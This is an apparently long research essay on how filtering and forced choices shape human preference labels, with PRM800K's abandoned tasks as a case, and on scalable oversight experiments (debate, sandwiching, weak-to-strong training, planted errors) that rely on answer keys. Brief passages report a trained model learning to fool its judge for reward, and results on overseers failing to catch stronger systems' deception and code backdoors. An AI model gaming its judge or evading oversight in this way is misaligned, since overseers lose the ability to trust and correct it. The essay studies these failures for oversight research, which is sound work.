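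For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues filtered samples by the spread of their ratings, which removed about 10% of them. They could also drop two of a sample's five ratings and keep the sample. Without the two lowest, scores of 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 would become 5, 5 and 4, and the average would rise from 3.2 to 4.7. The remaining ratings would show close agreement on a reply that two of the five raters thought was bad.

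More recently, developers have used agreement from AI judges to decide which items to keep. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tests models that judge answers about very long videos. For each question, one model writes a correct answer and four wrong ones of increasing severity. A second model then watches the relevant video and ranks the wrong answers. The pipeline keeps the set only if this ranking matches the intended order exactly, out of 24 possible orders. It rewrites sets that fail and, after six attempts, discards the video segments they were based on. People agreed with the intended preference on 93% of a sample of 152 finished pairs. This is good evidence that people can judge the pairs that were kept, but it can't show how often they could have judged the sets that failed.

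### What filtering does to the results

The case for filtering is that noise harms training. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and a tenth of the labels are then flipped by accident. The data will show A preferred 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.5. The reward model would still rank A first, but would need more data to do so reliably. Errors that all point the same way are worse, because more data only reinforces them. The case for filtering is consistent with B-Pref, where wrong answers from simulated judges did more damage than skipped ones.

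Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their summary data "generally hurt reward model accuracy". Labels that judges had given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but using them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help either. The team had trained its labelers, given them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest, so there were probably fewer careless labels to remove than in data from an anonymous crowd.

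People could also judge many of the difficult comparisons with more effort. Researchers on the project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed them. Some of that rise may have come from people deferring to colleagues. Still, filtering out disagreements before the discussion would have removed many comparisons that people could settle by talking. Other comparisons would have stayed split. When seven labelers compared two summaries of a post by a nervous bride, four chose the one that covered more but contained an inaccuracy, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the main point.

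Stiennon and colleagues kept uncertain labels for training but removed them from the data they used to choose between reward models. They found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, excluding comparisons where either person was indifferent. Both measurements therefore cover only the clearer comparisons.

Researchers can also remove raters instead of items. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and looked for raters who gave very different scores to prompts with similar meanings. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of nearly the same request. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful.

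When a team excludes raters, every prompt stays in the dataset, but with fewer ratings and sometimes the opposite label. The team could truthfully report that it had excluded no items, even though nearly one label in five depended on which raters it had excluded.

The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average. The paper's abstract attributes a shift of this size to filtering, but in the experiment it is the gap between the two halves. If both halves rated the same number of prompts, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because someone who gives almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

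### Forced choices and unfinished reading

Filters work on the answers that judges gave, and many interfaces don't let judges say that they can't tell. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that a rating scale with an even number of points rules out ties. Some early chatbot research used an eight-point scale, while Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, offers a tie. But a tie button doesn't separate judges who find the answers equal from judges who can't tell. Nakano and colleagues counted each tie as half a vote for each answer, so a tie from a judge who had no idea trained the reward model to treat the answers as equal.

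When three judges must choose between two options, every item gets a majority, even if all three guessed. Survey researchers have long known that people will offer opinions they don't hold, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite work showing that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. If a preference dataset lacks that option, readers can't tell how many of its labels came from people who would have chosen it.

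Judges may also form a preference without reading everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred on-screen text so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies. They often decided before finishing a reply. The words they skipped clustered near the end, and they skipped more of the reply they rejected (about 22 words on average) than of the one they chose (about 16).

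Stopping early can be sensible if a reply is plainly bad from the first line, but a judge who does so will miss a serious mistake or a good correction in the last sentence. Lambert lists a bias that fits this behaviour, in which the beginning of an answer influences the preference too much. Reading with a mouse is slow, so people may have skipped more than they normally would. But the study left out the longest tenth of the texts, where people are presumably most tempted to skip.

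The recorded label is the same whether or not the judge reached the end, and agreement between judges doesn't reveal the difference. People who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and people who disagreed 57%. (The measure misses short words that a reader only glances at, so full coverage would be well below 100%.)

Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally popular options, that corresponds to any two judges agreeing about 62% of the time and all three agreeing on roughly 44% of pairs of replies. Requiring unanimity would therefore delete more than half of the dataset. People who disagreed had read slightly more slowly and switched between the two replies more often, as people do with a difficult choice, so the rule would not mainly delete rushed work. However, people who agreed were more likely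 to have gone back and reread something, which points the other way.

### Keeping disagreement as data

Researchers can keep contested items and train on the split of votes. If three of five judges prefer A, the target is a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between the two answers' scores. A majority label would treat the same item as a clear win for A, and a filter might remove it. Keeping the votes makes the most sense when judges disagree because they want different things, as in most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined in Diverging Preferences.

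Contested items also matter for testing. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of several thousand items, many of them from SNLI. The best models of the time were almost perfect on items where people largely agreed, but barely better than guessing on items where they didn't. A benchmark without the contested items would have hidden this weakness.

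A 3–2 vote looks the same whether five people held firm views or all five guessed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest separating these cases by showing the same person the same item again. Someone with a settled preference will usually repeat it, while someone who is guessing often won't. In one dataset, a single person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Two people who honestly disagree would each pass this test, so failing it is a better reason to drop a label than disagreement is. The test would still miss a judge who always picks the longer answer. It also requires repeat ratings from the same person, which the most widely used preference datasets rarely include.

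## Mathematics solutions that labelers gave up on

Nobody can examine most of the exclusions described so far, because the researchers published no record of the items they dropped. PRM800K, a set of human judgments on mathematics solutions that OpenAI released in 2023, is an exception because it includes the tasks that labelers abandoned. Each record shows how the task ended.

### Labeling steps and labeling answers

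Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the data for *Let's Verify Step by Step* to compare training a reward model on labels for final answers with training it on labels for each step. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so an answer label marks the solution as right even though a step label would mark the crossing-out as wrong.

The problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems with known answers, so a program can check final answers at almost no cost, but people have to label the steps. OpenAI's labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral (correct, but no progress), and in most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

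A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies those probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten gets 0.1 instead, the score drops to 0.08.

Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues gave them the answer because it can help people notice their own misunderstandings. Knowing the answer probably let labelers judge more solutions, but the labels don't measure how well the same people would have judged solutions without it. The team admitted labelers to the main phase only if they agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

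The main phase produced about 95% of the data. In this phase, a program graded the model's solutions, and the team showed labelers the wrong ones that the current reward model rated highest. Labelers were therefore usually looking for a real mistake, but it was often well hidden.

### The quarter left out of training

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They trained on about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, so they left out about 26% of each.

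The 26% that the team removed includes both labels from tasks that the labeler couldn't complete and labels from quality-control questions, where researchers had already marked the errors. The paper gives no separate count for either group, so the share of solutions that people couldn't judge can't be worked out from this figure.

Quality control could account for much of the gap. A labeler who worked through the whole main phase would have done 30 test questions and at most 10 to 20 quality-control problems in each of ten rounds, or 130 to 230 in all. One hundred such labelers (an invented number) could account for 13,000 to 23,000 of the 26,600 missing solutions. Based on the published totals alone, labelers could have abandoned anywhere from almost no tasks to about a quarter of them. But the released files mark the quality-control questions, so anyone can separate them from the abandoned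 tasks.

### How each task ended

Each record has a field with one of four endings.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| solution | The labeler reached a step that gave the correct answer |
| found_error | The labeler marked a step as negative, which ended the task |
| bad_problem | The labeler reported the problem as broken |
| give_up | The labeler got stuck and moved on |

These endings distinguish broken problems from ones the labeler gave up on, but "give_up" can mean either that the problem was taking too long or that the instructions were unclear. The record also includes the time spent, which might help separate the two, since someone who quits after ten minutes has probably hit a hard problem. Labelers could also flag single steps they didn't know how to label, but they rarely did.

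Lightman and colleagues break down their reward models' accuracy by problem difficulty, but not the give-ups, and nobody else appears to have published that breakdown. A reader could work it out from the released files:

1. Remove the quality-control and screening questions.
2. Match each problem to its entry in MATH, which lists a difficulty level.
3. At each level, divide the number of "give_up" tasks by the number of all remaining tasks.

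Suppose labelers gave up on 50 of 5,000 easy tasks and 1,600 of 20,000 hard ones. The overall rate would be 6.6%, but the rate would be 1% for easy tasks and 8% for hard ones, so the training data would be missing a larger share of labels for hard problems.

Labelers stop at the first error, so a solution that goes wrong in its second line gives them little chance to get stuck. If solutions to hard problems tend to go wrong early, the give-up rate per task will understate how hard those problems are to judge. Give-ups per step read would be worth calculating as well. The result would also apply only to the kind of solution that labelers saw, mostly wrong ones that looked convincing.

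For the main phase, the records also include the reward model's score for each solution before labeling. Comparing these scores for abandoned and finished solutions at the same difficulty level would show whether labelers gave up more often on the most convincing solutions. If they did, the missing labels would be the ones most useful for training the reward model.

Later users can easily lose this information. *prm800k denorm*, a script that converts the data to a more convenient format, produces three versions. One keeps only the tasks that ended in "solution", and none has a column for give-ups. Someone who downloads a converted version can't do the calculation above, and may not know that the original files allow it. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, keeps its 67 withdrawn rows, out of 1,600, in the release with a code for what went wrong. This makes the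 same kind of loss less likely. The paper leaves those rows out of all its counts.

### The 30-second rule

Labelers also had to deal with steps that were correct but hard to check. Under OpenAI's instructions for the main phase, a good step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, or somewhat longer if the labeler is rusty in that area. Labelers may use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick search. If they would need pencil and paper, they have to mark the step as bad because the model hasn't explained it well enough. Lightman and colleagues give a shorter version of the rule in an appendix, where positive and neutral steps contain only computations that are easy to verify and all other steps are negative.

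Suppose a model correctly factors a long polynomial in one line. If the labeler skips the line, the reward model learns nothing from it. Under OpenAI's rule, the line instead becomes a negative example, and the reward model learns to give similar lines a low score. If it gives this line 0.2 and the nine other steps 0.98 each, the correct solution scores 0.17, the product of its step scores. A wrong solution with nine steps at 0.98 and a subtle mistake at 0.5 scores 0.42, so it ranks higher than the correct one.

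Such a task is recorded as "found_error", the same as a real mistake, so it would not appear in a count of give-ups. The labeler also stops there, so the later steps have no labels.

The rule is reasonable if the aim is reasoning that people can follow, which Lightman and colleagues list as an advantage of step labels. A model can often satisfy it by breaking a long step into several short ones. (This is a small disadvantage to the solution's score, because multiplying the probabilities slightly favours solutions with fewer steps.) But under this rule, the same low score can mean either "wrong" or "too hard to check in the time allowed".

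Some of these cases are probably recoverable. A reader could use pencil and paper to recheck the steps marked negative in solutions that reached the right answer. Some of those steps would turn out to be wrong, like the crossed-out sixes, and others would be correct but took too long to check. *VersaPRM* cites an estimate that PRM800K's labels are about 80% accurate, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the errors come from this rule.

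### The evidence for step labels

In the paper's best-known result, a system using step labels solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. For each problem, a version of GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, the reward model picked one, and a program checked its final answer. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) reports 72.4% for a reward model trained on answer labels and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The system using step labels therefore solved 29 more problems than the one using answer labels.

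The problems that labelers gave up on are unlikely to explain the step-trained model's advantage. The team drew the 500 test problems at random and graded solutions by their answers, so the test includes the kinds of problem that labelers may have abandoned during training. Any damage from the missing labels should have lowered the step-trained model's score. That model also did better at all five levels of difficulty.

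The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two reward models had different training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on smaller models, using their large step-trained reward model as the judge. Both kinds of label now came from the same solutions, and step labels again produced better results. But this judge always gives a label, and it was trained on labels from people following the 30-second rule. The second comparison therefore shows that step labels are more informative when a judge can always supply them, but it doesn't show what happens when people often can't. Lightman and colleagues also note that an earlier study found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems, which they attribute to that study's smaller amount of step feedback.

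All of this work depended on known answers. A program used them to find wrong solutions to show to labelers, the labelers used them as a guide, and the final test used them for grading. Studies of how people can oversee AI often need an answer key for similar reasons. Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models on 234 recent questions from physics, chemistry and calculus exams and from mathematics competitions, where step labels again did better, 72.9% to 63.8%. These questions also have short answers that a program can check. The researchers write that it is "unknown how broadly these results will generalize beyond the domain of math".

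### Step labels in law, history and biology

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models trained on mathematics help in other fields, using multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They used reward models to weight the votes of 16 solutions to each question, and compared the result with a plain majority vote. One of the best models trained on mathematics, which they describe as trained on PRM800K, added 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2 to 3 in chemistry and physics. In law, history and philosophy it added less than 0.4 points, or roughly half a question out of about 150 per subject.

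Step labels can still be useful in law. Zeng and colleagues had a language model label steps in all 14 subjects and trained a new reward model on the results. In law, the new model gained 7.9% over majority voting, compared with 1.3% for the reward model trained on mathematics. Much of the earlier model's weakness in law therefore came from having labels only for mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues gave their AI labeler a version of OpenAI's rule, with instructions that class "unverifiable" steps as bad along with incorrect ones. That rule may work less well in law or history, where a sound step can rest on a source the labeler doesn't have. The labeler also received the correct answer. When they removed both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, its agreement with their own checks on solutions it had called correct fell from 83% to 7%. Because they removed both at once, it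 isn't clear which mattered more, but multiple-choice questions at least have a correct answer to provide.

More recent projects have extended step labels to tasks that have no short final answer, and they differ in how they treat doubtful steps. *StepSafe* (2026) labels the steps of AI agents for safety. One model proposes a label, a second accepts, revises or rejects it, and steps without a defensible label are set aside. *BioPRM* (2026) labels the steps of laboratory protocols as correct or incorrect, with no third value for a step that can't be judged from the text.

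### Labels from a proof checker

Mathematical proofs have no final answer to check, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check their steps mechanically if someone writes them in its formal language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and Lean. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the results became the labels for the prose. The verifier they trained on these labels reads only the prose.

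The researchers trained two copies of the same small model for the same number of updates, one on PRM800K's human labels and one on their own labels, and tested both copies on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human labels (PRM800K) | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench | 83.0 | 74.9 |

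The human labels gave better results than the Lean labels on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The Lean labels had their largest advantage on the team's own benchmark, so their advantages on other benchmarks are better evidence. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

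The verifier trained on human labels accepted about 79% of the olympiad proofs, although human graders had marked only 30% as correct. If the 30-second rule had trained it to reject solutions that are hard to check, it should have accepted too few proofs. This result is some evidence that the rule's effect is small, at least in this retrained version and on proofs unlike the ones its labelers saw.

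Checking proofs with Lean avoids human fatigue and the need for a 30-second limit, but it excludes mathematics that nobody has yet formalised. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorem statements that were already formalised, nearly all from two public collections. Of these, 13,940 produced a labeled proof, 13,007 remained after duplicates and unsuitable text were removed, and 10,634 passed quality control. The published counts don't measure how much unformalised mathematics was left out.

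Correct steps can also end up as negative examples, because the prose may be sound while its Lean version fails for a technical reason. A blind check by another AI model found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labeled as wrong. The team then removed all proofs whose first failure seemed to lie in the formal code. But in each of the two largest remaining error categories, the checking model still rated 13 of 30 flagged steps as sound.

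## Oversight experiments that need an answer key

OpenAI's labelers could see the correct final answer while they checked the steps of a solution. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems without such an answer, on work they couldn't judge unaided. For instance, two AI systems might argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them, or one model might point out flaws in another's work.

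It is hard to tell whether these methods work. Suppose someone reads a debate between two AI systems about a bridge design and concludes that the bridge is safe. To score that verdict, a researcher needs to know whether the bridge is safe. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that tasks requiring scalable oversight are by definition hard for people to evaluate, which also makes it hard to verify that an oversight method works. Researchers therefore pick tasks with an answer key and make them hard by withholding something from the judges, such as time, expertise or a document.

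In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to sorting items into two classes, such as true and false statements, without the correct labels. He says this "seems, a priori, impossible", but argues that researchers can still measure progress with substitutes for the labels. They have mostly observed outcomes, such as the result of running a program, or paid someone more expert for better labels. He expects neither to be enough in the long run, because many questions have no good outcome to observe and at some point there will be no better expert to hire.

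### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get good work out of the model, and the experts come in only at the end to check the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training ask a language model for medical advice, and doctors then review its answers.

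Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version in which published answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Participants could chat with a language model that often made mistakes.

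| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Today's models are far stronger than the one in this experiment, but later studies still rely on the same basic arrangement.

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people, five for MMLU and five for QuALITY, and excluded the top scorer in each group from the results. Working alone, these two had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. With them included, the averages for people working alone would have been about 63% and 57%. The researchers excluded them because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack the relevant skill, whereas exclusions in human-feedback research usually remove items that the judges can't judge. They report the exclusion and call it a "real but unavoidable selection effect"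 that makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody supervising a model on an open question gets that feedback. The feedback probably had little effect here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

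The participants' confidence would have been a poor replacement for the answer key. When their combined vote on an MMLU question was 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, they were right 81% of the time. They also found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it tended to invent things. Of all the questions in the experiment, these were the most like tasks that have no answer key.

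### Judges who can't see the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY to test debate, a method other researchers had proposed in 2018. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the arguments and any quotations, which a program checked against the text, but not the story itself. For comparison, in a setup called consultancy, some judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

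| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The questions were hard mainly because the debaters had information that the judges lacked. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues also chose questions with very clear answers. They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time had answered it correctly and rated it answerable and unambiguous, and if fewer than half of the annotators who had 45 seconds with the story got it right. The paper describes this filter in full, but the 88% was measured only on questions where all the annotators with unlimited time agreed. Even with these questions, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong.

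Khan and colleagues also chose their dataset after some failures, which they describe in an appendix. When the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information, debate did worse than other ways of answering on nine of ten benchmarks. When a weaker model judged stronger debaters, debate didn't help either. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case. On some other datasets, the model defending the wrong answer often conceded. The researchers recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories give both sides something to quote.

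Khan and colleagues found a way to rate debaters without an answer key, by how often the debaters persuaded a judge. As persuasiveness increased, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. They therefore needed the answer key to tell whether a higher rating was a good or bad sign in each set-up.

### Nine tasks with different results

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the QuALITY result held elsewhere. They turned nine existing datasets into questions with two possible answers and used 128 questions from each. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated the answers, and four models of varying strength judged the debates. The researchers scored the verdicts against the datasets' labels.

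| Type of task | What the judge lacks | Debate compared with the judge answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (3 datasets) | An article that the debaters can read | Better for three judges, no better for the weakest |
| Closed (5 datasets) | Nothing except skill or knowledge | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1); worse for the weakest judge and for the judge identical to the debaters |
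| Questions with images (1 dataset) | Nothing; the only judge was identical to the debaters | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate beat direct answering on the extractive tasks but had at best a small advantage on the closed tasks, so a team's conclusion about debate would have depended on which tasks it ran. Even on the extractive tasks, every judge did better when it could read the article than it did with debate.

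Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Judges of debates noticed wrong choices much more often, although they accepted right ones slightly less often.

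### Strong models with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. The OpenAI team's method works like this:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. It will get some wrong.
2. Train a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

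The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only copied its teacher, mistakes included, would also score 60%, giving a share of 0.

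On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does, students usually recovered about 10%. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the share on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Leike said that anyone who had seen only the language results would have expected the method to work much better on reward modelling than it did.

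The answer key for the reward-modelling task is unusual because it consists of people's comparisons of ChatGPT replies. It therefore covers only comparisons that somebody made, and a student model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken person would be marked wrong.

Burns and colleagues say they also checked their methods against the answer keys many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. On the language tasks, stopping a student's training when its true accuracy peaked, instead of letting it run to the end, raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points. They call this "cheating" because it requires known answers.

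### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies use stronger models and better comparisons, but they still score the verdicts against known answers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 from AI systems' arguments, without access to the scientific articles, and scored their judgments against whether each claim was true. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own answer key of 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten little-known technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so the debates mostly undid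 mistaken beliefs and left people only a little better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the models that read the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068).

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model (the judge) gave the verdict. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling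 right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debates for training as well as testing. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions to determine its reward. In the debate version, the model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without criticism and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. After the peak, the model trained without criticism learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer when the judge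 read criticism.

The researchers consider this stability more important than the two extra points. On a task without an answer key, nobody could see that accuracy had peaked and that it was time to stop. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the two methods, not to train them, but they needed those answers to see that accuracy was falling.

### From known answers to unknown ones

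None of these teams set out to improve multiple-choice scores. Their results matter for work that nobody can judge only if an argument like this one holds:

1. The method makes judges more accurate on tasks with an answer key.
2. The handicap that researchers give those judges is similar to the limits people face on tasks nobody can judge.
3. Tasks with a key don't differ from tasks without one in any other way that affects the method.
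4. People can set the method up, and decide when to trust it, without a key.
5. So the method will make judges more accurate on tasks that nobody can judge.

How much a method improves accuracy depends on what it is compared with. Debate has beaten consultancy fairly consistently. Its advantage over a judge who answers the question without help is large when debaters can read something the judge can't, but small or absent in most other cases. Carro's human judges are an exception because they improved on their own earlier answers with no document hidden from them.

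It isn't clear that the handicaps are realistic either. A judge who hasn't read the story can still understand evidence quoted from it. A person judging a proof in an unfamiliar field may see every line and still not follow it, which is closer to the closed tasks, where debate did worse. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why using weak models in place of people may make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more readily than the student models in the experiment copied a small model's errors. The student models had also probably seen material like the test questions in their original training data, which makes the right answers easier to bring out.

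Some evidence suggests that results with model judges carry over to people. Leike describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a small model could check. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. (The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds.) In Carro's experiments, by contrast, debate helped people but not most of the model judges, although the strongest model judges started at about 85% and had less room to improve.

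The weakest assumption in these experiments is that tasks with an answer key are otherwise like tasks without one. Most of the questions in these datasets are short and have one correct answer, and Khan's questions also passed a filter for agreement.

Much of the work people would like to supervise is long and has no single correct answer. Elasky and colleagues say their findings are still untested on work such as creative writing or designing experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and similar proposals work on research tasks that are hard to supervise. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank oversight methods for AI agents, partly because open-ended work often lacks labels.

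Researchers can set up parts of these methods without an answer key. Khan and colleagues tuned their debaters for persuasiveness instead of accuracy, and chose their human judges by agreement and the quality of their explanations. Researchers can also see some failures without a key. In early runs of the 2026 debate training, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers gave it a word limit. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before using debate, whether the critic beats the judge at spotting wrong solutions and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Researchers can check the second by reading transcripts, but they need an answer key to check the first.

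The argument is therefore incomplete, but the experiments are still worth running because they can at least rule out weak methods. If a method can't help a judge with a settled question, there is little reason to expect it to help with an unsettled one.

### Widening the gap and extending the trend

One reply is that researchers can make the judge weaker in steps, measure how the results change, and extend the trend to the final case instead of testing it directly.

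*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures how often oversight succeeds in four games between an overseer and a stronger system. It expresses the gap in strength in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A 400-point lead makes a player roughly a ten-to-one favourite. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

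Trends like these are useful for planning, but they differ a lot between tasks. For a given weak teacher, Burns and colleagues found that larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on language benchmarks but less on chess puzzles, so extending either trend to the other task would give the wrong forecast. Trends can also change with a method's settings. In the 2026 debate training, a weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for it.

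A more basic limit is that every point on such a curve comes from a task with known answers. The curve can show what happens as the judge gets weaker, but not what happens when people could no longer agree on an answer to the question.

### Waiting for the answer

For some questions, the answer key becomes available later. Researchers could have judges use debate to predict which of two proposed experiments will work, record the verdicts, and then run both experiments. This would be a stronger reply than extrapolating from a trend, because it would test debate on a question that nobody could answer at the time.

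Researchers can also have an answer key for a task that people judge poorly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task on which human labels were only 60% accurate, but the researchers could still score a model because the correct answers were on record.

But waiting works only for some tasks. Leike, for example, wouldn't want to find out whether an AI agent's actions harm somebody by letting the harm happen. In other cases the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the work, as when a strong legal brief loses because of the facts. And when people must choose one of two plans, they usually see only how the chosen one turns out. A test built on later outcomes would therefore favour quick, safe tasks on which researchers can try both options.

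### Planting errors

Researchers can also create part of an answer key by adding flaws to a piece of work on purpose. Leike calls these flaws "tampers". Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse, and a good judge should prefer the original.

His team at OpenAI used this to train a model to criticise code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded each one, and the critic learned to point them out. It missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. The team then tested whether the critic helped people tell working programs from faulty ones when a model had written the programs and nobody had planted errors. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

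Leike warns that the choice of planted errors matters a lot and that natural-looking ones are difficult to make. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic slips but only 30% of mistaken assumptions. A test that plants only slips would show a 90% catch rate. But if four out of five natural errors are mistaken assumptions and the rest are slips, reviewers would catch only 42% of natural errors (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%). Leike suggests training models to plant errors that are as subtle and severe as possible. That makes the test harder, but researchers still can't check whether it includes the kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

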